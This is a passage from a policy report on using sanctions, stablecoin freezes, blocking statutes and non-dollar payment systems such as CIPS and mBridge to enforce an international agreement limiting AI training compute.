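Tether replied that it had supported freezes of nearly $550 million in Iran-linked USDT in 2026, according to Reuters' *Tether USDT aids Iran funding, Senate report says* (2026). In October its chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, claimed that Iran-linked volumes had fallen 94 percent since 2023 and that Tether froze addresses an average of four weeks before OFAC listed them. Nobody appears to have verified the 94 percent figure, though CoinGape reports that TRM Labs found USDT's share of the volume in Iranian wallets fell from 67 percent in 2025 to 14 percent by August 2026. But a falling share could mean that Iranians moved to tokens that are harder to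 freeze, in which case the freezes have done more to change how Iran pays than to reduce its payments. TRM is also Tether's partner in a joint unit against financial crime, so confirmation from a firm without that tie would be more convincing.

### How analytics firms count

Blockchain addresses don't include names, so analytics firms work out who controls them. When one bitcoin payment draws on several addresses, the same person probably holds all the keys, so firms group those addresses together. Firms also send small payments to an exchange to learn which addresses it uses. They add addresses from sanctions lists, court papers and leaks, then look for wallets that behave similarly. One label can identify thousands of addresses, so a mistake can implicate thousands of innocent users.

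Chainalysis estimated that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025, with sanctioned parties responsible for most of the increase over 2024. TRM Labs put illicit volume at $158 billion. The firms disagree much more about the parts than about the total. For A7A5 alone, over roughly its first year, TRM counted about $72 billion, Chainalysis $93 billion and Elliptic more than $100 billion.

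The cut-off dates differ, and the treatment of transfers between wallets with the same owner may differ too. Only about half a billion dollars' worth of A7A5 was in circulation, so a turnover of $100 billion means each token moved about 200 times on average. If a trader swaps the same $1 million back and forth ten times, the ledger records $10 million of activity even though Russia has bought nothing extra.

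Chainalysis estimated Iran's crypto economy at $7.78 billion in 2025, and found that addresses linked to the Revolutionary Guards received more than half of the value in the fourth quarter. The rest includes transactions by ordinary people protecting their savings from inflation. A firm's total for sanctions-related activity can change by billions of dollars depending on whether it includes those transactions.

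All three firms sell compliance software to banks, exchanges and governments, so they benefit when customers believe that the danger is large and that software can detect it. This incentive doesn't make their figures wrong, and their labels have helped investigators find money. But the firms rarely publish enough for outsiders to check a total, so the figures are most useful for following one firm's series over time.

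### What the GENIUS Act requires

Tether freezes wallets partly by choice, but the GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, makes freezing a legal duty for companies with US permission to issue payment stablecoins. FinCEN and OFAC explain in their proposed rule that these issuers must be able to block, freeze and reject unlawful transactions, and must obey court or federal agency orders to seize, freeze or destroy tokens or prevent their transfer. The act also requires issuers to run a sanctions compliance programme. Baker McKenzie's *US Treasury Department Proposes Rule to Implement GENIUS Act's Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) notes that the rule would be OFAC's first binding requirement for a category of US companies to run such a programme, since it has relied on guidance until now.

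According to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026), an issuer's proposed duties continue after it sells a token and cover trading between people who have never dealt with it. But Sanneh (2026) reports in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* that regulators would require identity checks only for an issuer's direct customers, because they consider checking every holder unfeasible. An issuer would therefore have to stop a transfer to an address on OFAC's list, but would not have to find out who owned a new address. A laboratory that opened a new wallet for each purchase could get past these checks until someone traced the wallets to it.

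The rules for stablecoin issuers under the GENIUS Act were only partly finished in late 2026. On 21 October the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its main rule on reserves, redemption and licensing. Both the rule and the act take effect on 18 January 2027. The OCC left sanctions and money laundering to a separate rulemaking, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule, Establishing a Federal Framework* (2026). On 5 November, Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) still described the FinCEN and OFAC rule as a proposal. That rule would take effect 12 months after becoming final, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026), so its detailed requirements can't apply before late 2027.

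The GENIUS Act reaches foreign issuers through the American market. Exchanges and brokers may not offer a foreign company's token to people in the United States unless the company meets certain requirements, according to The Paypers' *OCC finalises GENIUS Act rule for stablecoin issuers* (2026). Among other things, the company must be able to carry out US freezing orders and must do so. Some limits on foreign tokens begin in January 2027, and a wider ban on dealing in non-compliant tokens follows in July 2028, according to The Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026).

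A foreign issuer can give up the American market rather than comply. The company behind A7A5 has no American customers to lose. Tether has a US arm, so it could sell a compliant token to Americans and keep selling USDT elsewhere. The act would then do little to stop USDT moving from a broker in Hong Kong to a reseller in Dubai. Washington could still threaten Tether's reserves, which is probably the stronger form of pressure at present.

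### Crypto flows beside oil revenue and data-centre costs

Crypto is small next to Iran's oil trade. Iran earned $48 billion from oil in 2025, or about $130 million a day, so the central bank's $507 million of USDT equals roughly four days of oil income. The whole $7.78 billion crypto economy equals about 16 percent of a year's oil revenue, and much of it has no connection to oil. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* accuses one broker, Ivan Obukhov, of processing over $100 million in crypto for Revolutionary Guard oil sales since 2023, which is less than one day's exports spread over about three years. Freezes are also small on this scale. Fox Business' *Treasury freezes $344M in crypto* reports an official estimate that a backlog of unsold oil would cost Iran another $170 million a day, so the $344 million frozen in April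 equals about two days of that loss.

The crypto market could absorb an AI programme's payments more easily than an oil exporter's. Buying the $3 billion cluster in the earlier example would take about 1.6 percent of all USDT in circulation. Holding that much unnoticed would be harder, since Tether froze two wallets that held far less. Large server makers also expect bank transfers, so someone would have to convert the coins into ordinary currency. A state could steal coins instead of buying them. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion, half the price of the cluster, from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The thieves quickly swapped what they could for coins with no issuer, to avoid a freeze.

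The 240-chip run needs only $7.5 million, and the laboratory might be able to rent the chips instead of buying them. Renting 240 H100s for four months at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $1.7 million, and some smaller cloud companies accept cryptocurrency. The laboratory could pay in weekly instalments of about $100,000, each from a different wallet. A stablecoin issuer would have little reason to notice any of these payments, but the cloud company would know that one customer had used 240 chips continuously for four months.

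## Counter-laws and the dispute over legitimacy

Violators can hide from US sanctions by using front companies and stablecoins, but governments that object to the sanctions can also resist them openly. They can pass blocking statutes, which forbid firms to obey another state's extraterritorial sanctions. The European Union has had one since 1996, and China first used its own in May 2026. These laws can't stop Washington from closing a bank's accounts, but they expose the bank to legal trouble at home if it drops a sanctioned customer.

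### The European blocking statute

In 1996 Congress passed two laws that threatened foreign companies with penalties, one over Cuba and the other over Iran and Libya. The EU replied that November with a regulation that lists the US laws in an annex and sets these rules for European people and companies:

- They may not comply with the listed laws, whether by doing something or by deliberately failing to do it.
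- They must tell the European Commission within 30 days if the laws affect their interests.
- If the laws cost them money, they may sue whoever caused the loss and recover it from that party's assets in Europe.

European courts must also refuse to enforce foreign judgments based on the listed laws. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply with those laws if not complying would seriously damage its own interests or the EU's.

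The EU also complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the Cuba law, but shelved the case when the Clinton administration agreed to waive the main penalties. The statute was therefore not tested against a US government that meant to carry out its threats. In 2007 Austria opened proceedings against BAWAG, a bank that had closed the accounts of about 100 Cubans because an American fund was buying it. BAWAG reopened the accounts after getting permission from the United States, so the statute helped the Cubans only because Washington made an exception.

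After President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the Commission added the restored Iran sanctions to the annex. Most large European firms left Iran anyway. Even the EU's lender, the European Investment Bank, declined to work there, because it raised much of its money in dollars from investors.

### A telephone contract worth €2,000 a month

The leading case on the statute began in November 2018, when Telekom Deutschland cancelled the telephone and internet contracts of Bank Melli's Hamburg branch. The United States had just reimposed sanctions on the Iranian bank. The contracts were worth about €2,000 a month, while Telekom's parent group earned around half its revenue in the United States.

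Bank Melli sued, and in December 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the ban on compliance applies even if no US official has given the company an order. Under the ruling, a company can normally end a contract without giving a reason, but if evidence suggests it was obeying US sanctions, it has to prove that it had another motive. If it cannot, a court can reinstate the contract, unless this would impose a disproportionate loss on the company. In weighing that loss, the court should consider whether the company asked the Commission for an exemption, which Telekom had not done.

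The ruling made the statute easier to enforce, but Germany can still fine a company at most €500,000 for breaking it. Suppose, as a rough guess, that Telekom's group makes €3 billion a year in profit from its US business. Under the earlier decision rule, the fine and the lost contract would keep Telekom from cancelling only if it thought the chance of losing that business was below about one in 5,700.

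Exemptions weaken the statute further. The Commission allowed Clearstream, which belongs to the German stock exchange's group and holds securities for investors, to comply with some US sanctions. A German firm with Iranian state owners, which had lost access to its dividends, challenged the exemption, but the EU's General Court upheld it in 2023. The Commission probably had little choice, since Clearstream handles securities for much of Europe and losing its dollar access would have hurt many other customers.

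### Why INSTEX carried almost no trade

In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a company in Paris, to try to help companies keep trading with Iran. It would use the same netting as the exchange houses. An Italian buyer of Iranian pistachios could pay a German firm that had sold medicine to Iran, and a partner company in Tehran would match the medicine importer with the pistachio exporter so that one could pay the other.

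INSTEX had few imports to offset against exports, because Europe had almost stopped buying from Iran once its refiners no longer took Iranian oil. EU imports from Iran fell from more than €9 billion in 2018 to about €700 million in 2019. EU exports to Iran were around €4.5 billion in 2019, so INSTEX could have matched only about a sixth of them even if every trader had used it. France proposed a $15 billion credit line to fill the gap, but the plan depended on US approval.

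INSTEX also did nothing to protect the firms that used it. A drug maker could still lose its American customers if Washington objected to its trade with Iran. INSTEX began with goods such as medicine because US rules allowed their sale, but many companies had decided to avoid Iran altogether.

INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of medical goods worth about €500,000, in March 2020. Its owners closed it in 2023 and accused Iran of obstructing it. Iran had wanted a channel for oil money and probably saw little value in one for small medical orders. A similar channel could still help a violator make a single purchase of chips, if the violator found a seller willing to face sanctions.

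### China's order of 2 May 2026

China's Ministry of Commerce issued its blocking rules in January 2021 and left them unused for more than five years. Beijing called unilateral sanctions illegitimate but quietly let its largest companies comply, according to Bloomberg. On 2 May 2026, eight days after OFAC listed Hengli's refining business, the ministry ordered that the US sanctions on Hengli and four other refiners "shall not be recognized, enforced or observed".

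Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026) describes how the rules work:

1. A Chinese company reports to the ministry within 30 days if a foreign law stops it from doing normal business with a third country.
2. A group of government departments assesses whether the foreign law reaches too far beyond that country's borders.
3. If it does, the ministry may issue an order against complying with it.
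4. A company caught between the two governments can ask for an exemption. The ministry should normally decide within 30 days.
5. A Chinese party that loses money because someone obeyed the foreign law can sue them in a Chinese court.

The ministry can also fine people and companies in China that disobey an order, but the rules set no amount (Morrison Foerster, *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026*, 2026).

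The order is narrow, covering five refiners but not the ships and ports that OFAC has listed over the same trade. Stephenson Harwood's *China's first use of Blocking Rules against U.S. sanctions on Chinese refineries* (2026) describes it as aimed at secondary sanctions, with primary sanctions apparently unaffected. A lawyer quoted in Global Neighbours' *China counters U.S. sanctions on refineries with blocking order* says it mainly protects non-dollar business inside China. On this reading, a bank in Shanghai could refuse to send Hengli's dollars through New York, but could not close Hengli's renminbi account because of the sanctions.

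The order doesn't specify whom it binds, and lawyers disagree about whether it binds foreigners outside China. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) says the order applies to Chinese people and companies, foreign nationals in China and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign firms. Stephenson Harwood thinks it could also cover a Singaporean bank that refused to honour a letter of credit involving Hengli.

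### What the banks did

Chinese banks asked their regulator what the order meant. Within days, the regulator advised the largest banks to pause new renminbi loans to the five refiners, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Asks Banks to Pause New Loans to US-Sanctioned Refiner* (2026). The Standard's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US sanctioned refiners* (2026) adds that the regulator gave this advice verbally and told the banks not to call in existing credit. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

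If the report is right, one part of the Chinese government forbade compliance while another advised banks to comply in part. This mattered to Hengli, whose listed parent had expected to secure 235 billion yuan ($34.4 billion) of bank credit for the year. It also changes the decision rule for large Chinese banks. A bank that refused a new loan on its regulator's advice would hardly expect the commerce ministry to fine it, so the penalty in China for refusing was probably close to zero. Closing an existing account would have been riskier.

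Hengli denies ever trading with Iran. At least two of its Asian customers rushed to cancel orders after OFAC listed it, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions on China oil giant turn up heat on teapot refiners*. Geopolitechs reports that the group cut the refinery's stake in its Singapore trading company from 100 to 5 percent and transferred the rest to Chinese local government entities. The remaining stake is well below OFAC's 50 percent ownership threshold, though some traders doubted the change would reassure the trading company's partners.

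After visiting China in May, Trump said he was considering lifting the sanctions on the five refiners, according to Morrison Foerster. In August US officials still described Hengli as one of the largest buyers of sanctioned oil, The Jerusalem Post reported. In November Washington also sanctioned two Chinese companies over Cuba, reportedly for the first time. China's commerce ministry protested and reserved the right to respond, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct wrongful practices over sanctions on Chinese firms*.

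### Lawsuits in Chinese courts

Private lawsuits may worry foreign companies more than fines do. Zhong Lun's *A Preliminary Study of Dispute Resolution Practice under China’s Anti-Sanctions Legal Framework* found no published judgment under the 2021 blocking rules, but Chinese companies have already used the related Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

In the first such case, a Chinese shipyard contractor had done most of its work for a Swiss company when OFAC put the contractor on its sanctions list. The Swiss company withheld about $11.9 million. A court in Nanjing seized the company's ship, which was still at the yard, and released it only after the company deposited $14 million. The two sides then settled, and the contractor was paid from the deposit. Stephenson Harwood describes what seems to be the same dispute and says the European company obtained an OFAC licence before paying.

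The contractor had unusually strong leverage because a valuable ship was in China. Zhong Lun notes that a claim against a company with few Chinese assets would be much harder to collect. US power over small Chinese banks is similarly limited because they have little to lose in New York.

Two pending cases involve American banks. In July 2023 Haiyue Energy, a Chinese state-controlled company, sent about $40 million to a Hong Kong oil trader through two US correspondent banks, which never completed the transfers. OFAC listed the trader seven months later. The banks then told Haiyue that they had frozen the money or released it to OFAC. Haiyue has sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai for the full amount plus interest, Morrison Foerster reports. If Haiyue wins, an American bank could lose money in China for obeying US law.

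### China's limits on foreign investigators

China has also started to block foreign investigations. A regulation issued in April 2026 lets the government forbid anyone from helping with foreign legal measures it considers improper. The government used this power on 15 May against an EU inquiry into subsidies for Nuctech, a maker of security scanners. Debevoise notes that the regulation arguably applies outside China. Another April regulation restricts gathering information about Chinese supply chains.

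In August, China's commerce ministry banned people and organisations in the country from working with six American entities, including firms that trace where goods come from. Mondaq's *China Blacklists Six U.S. Supply Chain Tracing Providers* (2026) reports that the ministry accused the six of supporting US sanctions over forced labour.

These rules could be a bigger obstacle to an AI agreement than the order on refiners. An inspector checking whether a Chinese leasing company has passed servers to a violator would need sales records, site visits and people willing to answer questions. If helping a foreign investigator were illegal, even an innocent company might refuse. Members of an AI agreement would need to exempt the agreement's inspectors from such laws before any dispute began.

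### Does clearing a payment in New York give jurisdiction?

A government that blocks US sanctions usually argues that they break international law. In the case of the Mumbai tobacco company's dollar payments, the dispute is over whether the payments had enough connection to US territory. International law lets a state regulate conduct on its territory, foreign conduct that has substantial effects there, and a few other categories, such as the conduct of its own nationals. William Dodge, an American law professor, finds it hard to see how merely clearing a payment between two foreigners could have a substantial effect on the United States. He also doubts that IEEPA allows penalties for such payments. The act covers people and property under US jurisdiction, and American courts try to read statutes consistently with international law.

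The US government can reply that it doesn't need to show effects, because part of the payment took place on its territory, where Bank A in New York debited one account and Bank B credited another. This is a good argument for regulating the New York banks, but a weaker one for fining a tobacco company that never dealt with them and may not have known which route the payment would take.

OFAC published 127 enforcement actions between January 2017 and January 2025, with penalties of more than $3 billion. About a fifth of the actions relied at least partly on dollar clearing, but they produced about 60 percent of the penalties. OFAC has been more cautious since then, and none of its 15 enforcement actions between Trump's return to office and mid-May 2026 relied on dollar clearing alone.

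### The right to choose who uses your banks

Secondary sanctions don't need even this link. In the earlier example, a Malaysian bank handles a dirham payment that has no connection to the United States. Critics say that Washington has no right to make rules for that payment, and that its threat to sanction the bank interferes in Malaysia's affairs.

The best defence is that the United States acts only in New York and makes no rule for Malaysia. No general rule of international law requires a country to let foreign banks hold accounts in its banking system. If Washington could close the Malaysian bank's New York account for no reason, it is hard to see why it couldn't close it for serving a dangerous laboratory. The bank would still be free to serve the laboratory without that account.

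One objection is that a threat can be wrong even when the threatened act is legal. If losing its dollar accounts would ruin a bank, the bank has little real choice. But courts have been reluctant to treat economic pressure as unlawful intervention. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that a US trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule against intervention, although that embargo mainly restricted America's own trade.

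The defence justifies only refusing access, not fining the Malaysian bank for its dirham payment or prosecuting its employees. A law to enforce an AI agreement would therefore be easier to defend if it punished third parties only by closing or limiting their accounts.

Treaties can also limit a state's freedom to refuse. WTO rules limit discrimination in financial services, with an exception for security. In 2018 the International Court of Justice relied on a 1955 friendship treaty to order the United States to remove obstacles to Iran's imports of medicine, food and aircraft safety parts. The Trump administration said existing exemptions covered such goods and announced that it would leave the treaty.

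The UN General Assembly has condemned the US embargo on Cuba almost every year since 1992. The vote was 187 to 2 in 2024 and 165 to 7 in 2025, with 12 abstentions in 2025. The Assembly also regularly passes broader resolutions against unilateral coercive measures, usually by about 120 votes to 50. Most EU countries vote with the majority on Cuba but against the broader resolutions, because they use sanctions themselves and object mainly to sanctions that restrict European firms. The resolutions aren't binding, but they suggest that many governments would refuse to help if the US enforced an AI agreement on its own authority.

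### Has Washington used sanctions too often?

The US Treasury's 2021 sanctions review counted 9,421 designations, up from 912 in 2000, an average increase of nearly 12 percent a year. The review recommended tying each programme to a clear objective, working with allies and doing more to limit harm to civilians. It also warned that enemies and some allies were reducing their use of the dollar.

The number of sanctions listings isn't a very good measure of overuse. Front companies are easy to replace, so OFAC may list 20 of them while pursuing one Iranian bank. Listing one large Chinese bank would do far more than those 20 listings to make other countries look for alternatives to the dollar.

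Former officials have worried more about how Washington uses the dollar than about how many names are on its sanctions lists. In 2016 Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew warned that using secondary sanctions too freely could drive business away from the US financial system. In 2023 Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said that sanctions linked to the dollar could weaken its dominance over time.

Over-compliance causes more immediate harm. Suppose a charity sends $1 million a year to hospitals in a sanctioned country. Its bank earns $4,000 in fees and spends $6,000 checking the payments. The bank loses money on the account even with no risk of a fine, so a licence from OFAC gives it no reason to keep the customer. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, a group that represents non-profits, found that two-thirds of US non-profits working abroad had trouble with banks.

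Patients in Iran have suffered for similar reasons. After the United States restored sanctions in 2018, a Swedish company stopped supplying dressings for people with epidermolysis bullosa, a disease that makes the skin blister and tear, even though US rules exempted most medical goods.

The largest estimate of harm comes from the economists Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot, in a 2025 study of 152 countries in *The Lancet Global Health*. They associated unilateral sanctions with about 564,000 deaths a year, but found no clear effect on mortality from UN sanctions. Countries under sanctions often also have wars and failing governments, whose effects are hard to separate fully from those of sanctions. Weisbrot helps lead a think tank that has long opposed US sanctions. The exact number is therefore doubtful, but the evidence that broad sanctions can kill people is much stronger.

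Sanctions for breaking a compute limit need not affect food or medicine directly. Over-compliance would more likely hurt students, small cloud companies and researchers whose names or purchases looked suspicious to a bank.

### What empty threats cost

Using sanctions less isn't always the answer, because a bank that never sees a penalty stops fearing one. Suppose a bank thinks there is an even chance that Washington is serious, and that a serious government would carry out half its threats. After four threats with no penalty, the bank should put the chance that Washington is serious at

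0.5⁴ ÷ (0.5⁴ + 1) ≈ 6 percent

The Treasury threatened foreign banks with sanctions over Iran in April 2026, according to Asia Times' *China invokes rules to blunt US sanctions on teapot refiners* (2026). It repeated the threat in August, but did not list a large Chinese bank either time. When Treasury Secretary Bessent was asked in August why he didn't impose the penalties at once, he replied, "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?", according to The Maritime Executive's *US Treasury Says Sanctions on Iran's Bankers Are Coming Soon*. NDTV's *US' Iran D-Day Threat Hinges On Willingness To Hit China* notes that Trump had earlier threatened every buyer of Iranian oil and not followed through.

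Bessent's caution was reasonable, since China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals or medicines. But he had told Chinese banks why they might be safe. Edgard Kagan, a former US ambassador quoted in *Trump's new economic squeeze on Iran has a big challenge* (Tang and Amiri, 2026), expected Beijing to comply as little as it could without provoking an open confrontation.

The warnings about overuse and disuse are compatible, because Washington could make fewer threats and carry out a larger share of them. For an AI agreement, this would mean saving bank sanctions for serious breaches, such as a hidden frontier training run, and dealing with late paperwork in other ways. It would also mean not threatening banks so large that the United States would never cut them off.

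### When the violator is American

If a Chinese laboratory broke an AI agreement, Washington could threaten the banks that serve it anywhere in the world. Beijing couldn't do the same to an American laboratory, because few banks need renminbi as badly as they need dollars. China would have to use other leverage, such as withholding rare earths, which would hurt chipmakers but also carmakers and others with no connection to the laboratory.

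Giving China permission to retaliate wouldn't solve this. In 2007, after the United States broke trade rules on online gambling, WTO arbitrators allowed Antigua and Barbuda to withhold up to $21 million a year in protection for American intellectual property. More than 15 years later, Antigua was still asking for a settlement. China has far more leverage than Antigua, but it would still need a penalty that hurt the American laboratory more than it hurt China.

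The United States could also use the agreement against commercial rivals. In one week of October 2026, it sanctioned Zhisuan and MiraclePlus and ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching national security to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The US government had some evidence, since a jury had convicted Zhisuan's founder of stealing trade secrets. But American laboratories would gain customers if sanctions shut down a Chinese competitor, so other governments would have good reason to distrust a finding of guilt that came only from the United States.

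Washington might also give up the sanctions in exchange for other concessions. It settled the Halkbank case after Turkey helped with a ceasefire, and Trump considered helping the five refiners after a state visit. A laboratory that had broken a training limit could hope that its government would secure relief by buying soybeans or agreeing to a tariff deal.

The agreement would be fairer if it required equal penalties at home. A member could sanction a foreign violator only if its own law let regulators shut down a domestic laboratory's clusters for the same breach. In the United States, Congress would have to pass that law, since IEEPA does not cover purely American laboratories. China would still have to trust American officials to enforce it.

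### Who should authorise the penalties

The United States could act alone, or it could wait for a decision by the agreement's members or the UN Security Council.

| | United States alone | The agreement's members | Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that there was a breach | US officials | Members or an expert panel | At least nine of 15 states, with no veto |
| Who has agreed to the penalties | No other state | States that joined | All UN members have a duty to comply |
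| Could China block compliance under its 2021 rules? | Yes | Probably not, if China had joined and accepted the penalties | No |
| Likely speed | Days | Weeks, if the rules already exist | Months, or never |

The third row could make a large difference. According to Geopolitechs, China's blocking rules generally don't apply when China is carrying out its treaty obligations, and the commerce ministry defended the May order by saying that the US sanctions lacked UN authorisation. If China had accepted the penalties in advance, its banks could cut off a violator without breaking Chinese law. Beijing could still stop them, but it would break its own promise by doing so. States outside the agreement would keep their current objections.

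The Security Council can bind every state, but each permanent member can veto its decisions. The 2015 Iran deal was designed so that a veto couldn't block the return of UN sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that extension. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Although Russia and China had accepted the procedure in 2015, they called its use invalid and refused to recognise it or cooperate.

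An AI agreement could copy the idea. Limits on the violator's banks would begin 14 days after inspectors reported a breach unless the members voted to stop them, and the accused member would have no vote. This wouldn't work in the two-member executive council that Scher and colleagues propose, because the accused's main rival would have the only vote. The council would need other members that both governments trusted, or a technical panel that neither controlled.

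## Payment systems that avoid the dollar

A violator that has lost its access to dollars can try to do business in another currency. China, Russia and the wider BRICS group, which also includes Brazil, India, South Africa and several newer members, have spent years working on ways to make this easier. To replace the dollar for an ordinary trader, a rival system has to supply five things:

- messages, so that banks can tell each other whom to pay;
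- settlement, so that the money actually moves between them;
- a currency that sellers are willing to keep;
- liquidity, meaning enough trading in that currency for a firm to exchange a large sum quickly at a fair price;
- legal certainty, so that a firm knows the money is its own and that it can get it out.

The table compares the dollar with China's payment system CIPS, Russia's messaging network SPFS, and mBridge, a digital ledger that five monetary authorities share.

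| | Messages | Settlement | Currency sellers will keep | Liquidity | Legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar | SWIFT | Fedwire, CHIPS | Yes | Very deep | Strong, except for anyone Washington might sanction |
| CIPS | Its own, but many banks still need SWIFT | Yes, in renminbi | Mostly firms that buy from China | Good against the dollar, thin against most other currencies | Published rules, but China controls money crossing its border |
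| SPFS | Its own | No | Has no currency | None | Joining can bring sanctions |
| mBridge | Its own | Yes, in central-bank digital money | Almost all payments are in renminbi | Small | Little public information since 2024 |

### How a payment crosses CIPS

The Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) opened in October 2015. It carries payment messages and settles the payments, while SWIFT only carries messages, as Chorzempa (2026), a researcher at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, explained to a US congressional commission in *Testimony of Martin Chorzempa*. If a steel mill in Hebei owes a Brazilian mining company 100 million yuan (about $15 million) for iron ore, CIPS can both carry the payment message and settle the payment.

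1. The mill's bank, Bank C, is a direct participant, which means that it has an account in CIPS. It debits the mill and sends an instruction through the system.
2. CIPS moves 100 million yuan from Bank C's account to the account of Bank D, another direct participant.
3. The mining company's bank in São Paulo is an indirect participant and has no account in CIPS. Bank D adds the money to a renminbi account that the São Paulo bank holds with it, and sends word over SWIFT.
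4. The São Paulo bank credits the mining company.

CIPS accounts pay no interest, can't be overdrawn and must be empty at the end of the day, according to GMT8 Press (2025). Bank C therefore has to bring in enough renminbi before it can pay.

Bank D does the job that a New York correspondent bank does in a dollar payment. CIPS still relies on an intermediary, and Washington can threaten Bank D if the bank needs dollars for its other customers, as many direct participants do. These include First Abu Dhabi Bank and Singapore's United Overseas Bank, according to the French bank Natixis.

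A rule change in February 2026 could make threats of secondary sanctions less effective. Foreign direct participants in CIPS, China's cross-border yuan payment system, may now keep their CIPS funds with any qualified direct participant instead of a bank in China, according to Báo Mới's *Giao dịch nhân dân tệ qua hệ thống thanh toán*. This makes it easier for foreign banks to join, including those with little dollar business to lose.

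At the end of August 2026, CIPS had 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants, and nearly 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions used it, China's *Economic Daily* reported. It opened with 19 direct and 176 indirect participants. But the number of banks is a poor measure of independence from SWIFT, because indirect participants need SWIFT to reach the direct ones. In 2022, an estimated 80 percent of CIPS payments came with SWIFT messages, according to Steil's *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions*. That share has probably fallen, because the number of direct participants has grown by about half since 2024.

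Steil concludes that bypassing SWIFT weakens an important US sanctions tool. It makes payments harder to see, because investigators can't get records from SWIFT of messages sent through other systems. It matters less for secondary sanctions, which threaten a bank's dollar accounts whichever messaging system the bank uses.

### What the CIPS totals count

China's CIPS handled 182.8 trillion yuan ($27.4 trillion) in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a Bloomberg calculation cited by Báo Mới. Its growth had slowed from 43 percent in 2024 to 3 percent in 2025. CHIPS, which clears dollar payments in New York, would handle the same ten-month total in about fourteen business days at its average daily value for 2025.

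These figures can include more than trade, because the system's rules also cover exchanges of renminbi for foreign currency and the settlement of securities purchases, Coinlive reports. Greene (2026), in *The Hormuz Conflict and the Limits of Renminbi Internationalization*, found that only 18 percent of the renminbi payments between China and the Middle East in 2024 were for trade. Most seem to have been investments.

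The war with Iran shows how easy the totals are to misread. Average daily payments rose by nearly half between February and March 2026, to a record 920.5 billion yuan. Some analysts linked the rise to Iranian oil and to the tolls Iran demanded from ships in the Strait of Hormuz. By May the average had fallen to 673.9 billion yuan.

Greene thinks financial transactions explain part of the jump, because dollar and euro clearing in Hong Kong also rose sharply in March. His Hong Kong figures are monthly totals, though, and March had more working days than February, so they exaggerate the increase. Natixis also doubts the Iranian explanation, because renminbi payments over SWIFT rose at the same time and sanctioned parties can't use SWIFT. But front companies that no government has sanctioned can use it, so this doesn't rule out Iranian business either.

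Greene reports that Hong Kong's own renminbi clearing system handled more than three times as much as CIPS in 2025, and that its volume from March to June 2026 was about 7 percent lower than a year earlier. Some of the growth in CIPS may therefore be business that moved from other channels.

### Russia's SPFS

Russia's central bank began building SPFS, the System for Transfer of Financial Messages, after Western governments discussed cutting Russia off from SWIFT in 2014. Like SWIFT, it doesn't move money. If a bank in Moscow uses it to ask a bank in Almaty to pay a supplier, the two banks still need accounts with each other, or with a third bank, in a currency the supplier will accept.

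Much of the traffic on SPFS, Russia's financial messaging system, is between banks inside Russia, according to *Subduing the Enemy Without Fighting*, a commentary in Georgetown University's security-studies review. Russia and China settle 90 to 99 percent of their trade with each other in roubles and yuan, according to the same commentary. SPFS may carry some of the messages for that trade, but it couldn't have made the trade possible without yuan accounts.

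A foreign bank risks sanctions merely by joining SPFS. In November 2024 OFAC warned that it would treat joining as a red flag and could sanction member banks for operating in Russia's financial sector. The European Union had already forbidden EU banks operating outside Russia to connect to SPFS, and given itself the power to ban dealings with foreign banks that use it.

This threat is convenient for Washington because officials only have to show that the bank joined, without tracing a forbidden payment. In the earlier decision rule, joining raises p, the bank's chance of losing its US accounts, before the bank has earned anything from a Russian customer. A bank that expects only a few Russian payments a year has little reason to accept that risk, and may prefer to improvise another way to exchange instructions with its Russian partner.

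The same method would help enforce an AI agreement only if the violator's government built a special network. It would not help against a violator using CIPS, because CIPS members include banks from friendly countries and Washington could hardly threaten them all.

### mBridge

mBridge uses central-bank digital currencies, which are digital money that a central bank issues and stands behind. Each central bank issues its currency to commercial banks on a shared ledger. If a Thai bank owes money to a Chinese bank, it can pass digital renminbi straight to that bank, with no correspondent between them. When two banks exchange currencies, the ledger can make both transfers at the same moment, so neither has to pay first and hope that the other will follow.

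The members are the central banks of China, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation in Switzerland owned by central banks, helped develop the platform until October 2024, when it handed the project over to the members.

Accounts differ on why the BIS left mBridge. Kim (2026), in *China's mBridge CBDC Platform Settled $69bn in 18 Months, PBOC Official Says*, attributes the exit to fears that people would use the platform to evade sanctions. The BIS denied a political motive and said the project had matured. Chorzempa adds that Russia was promoting a similarly named but unrelated "BRICS Bridge" around that time, which made mBridge more controversial. The BIS therefore had reason to distance itself from the project.

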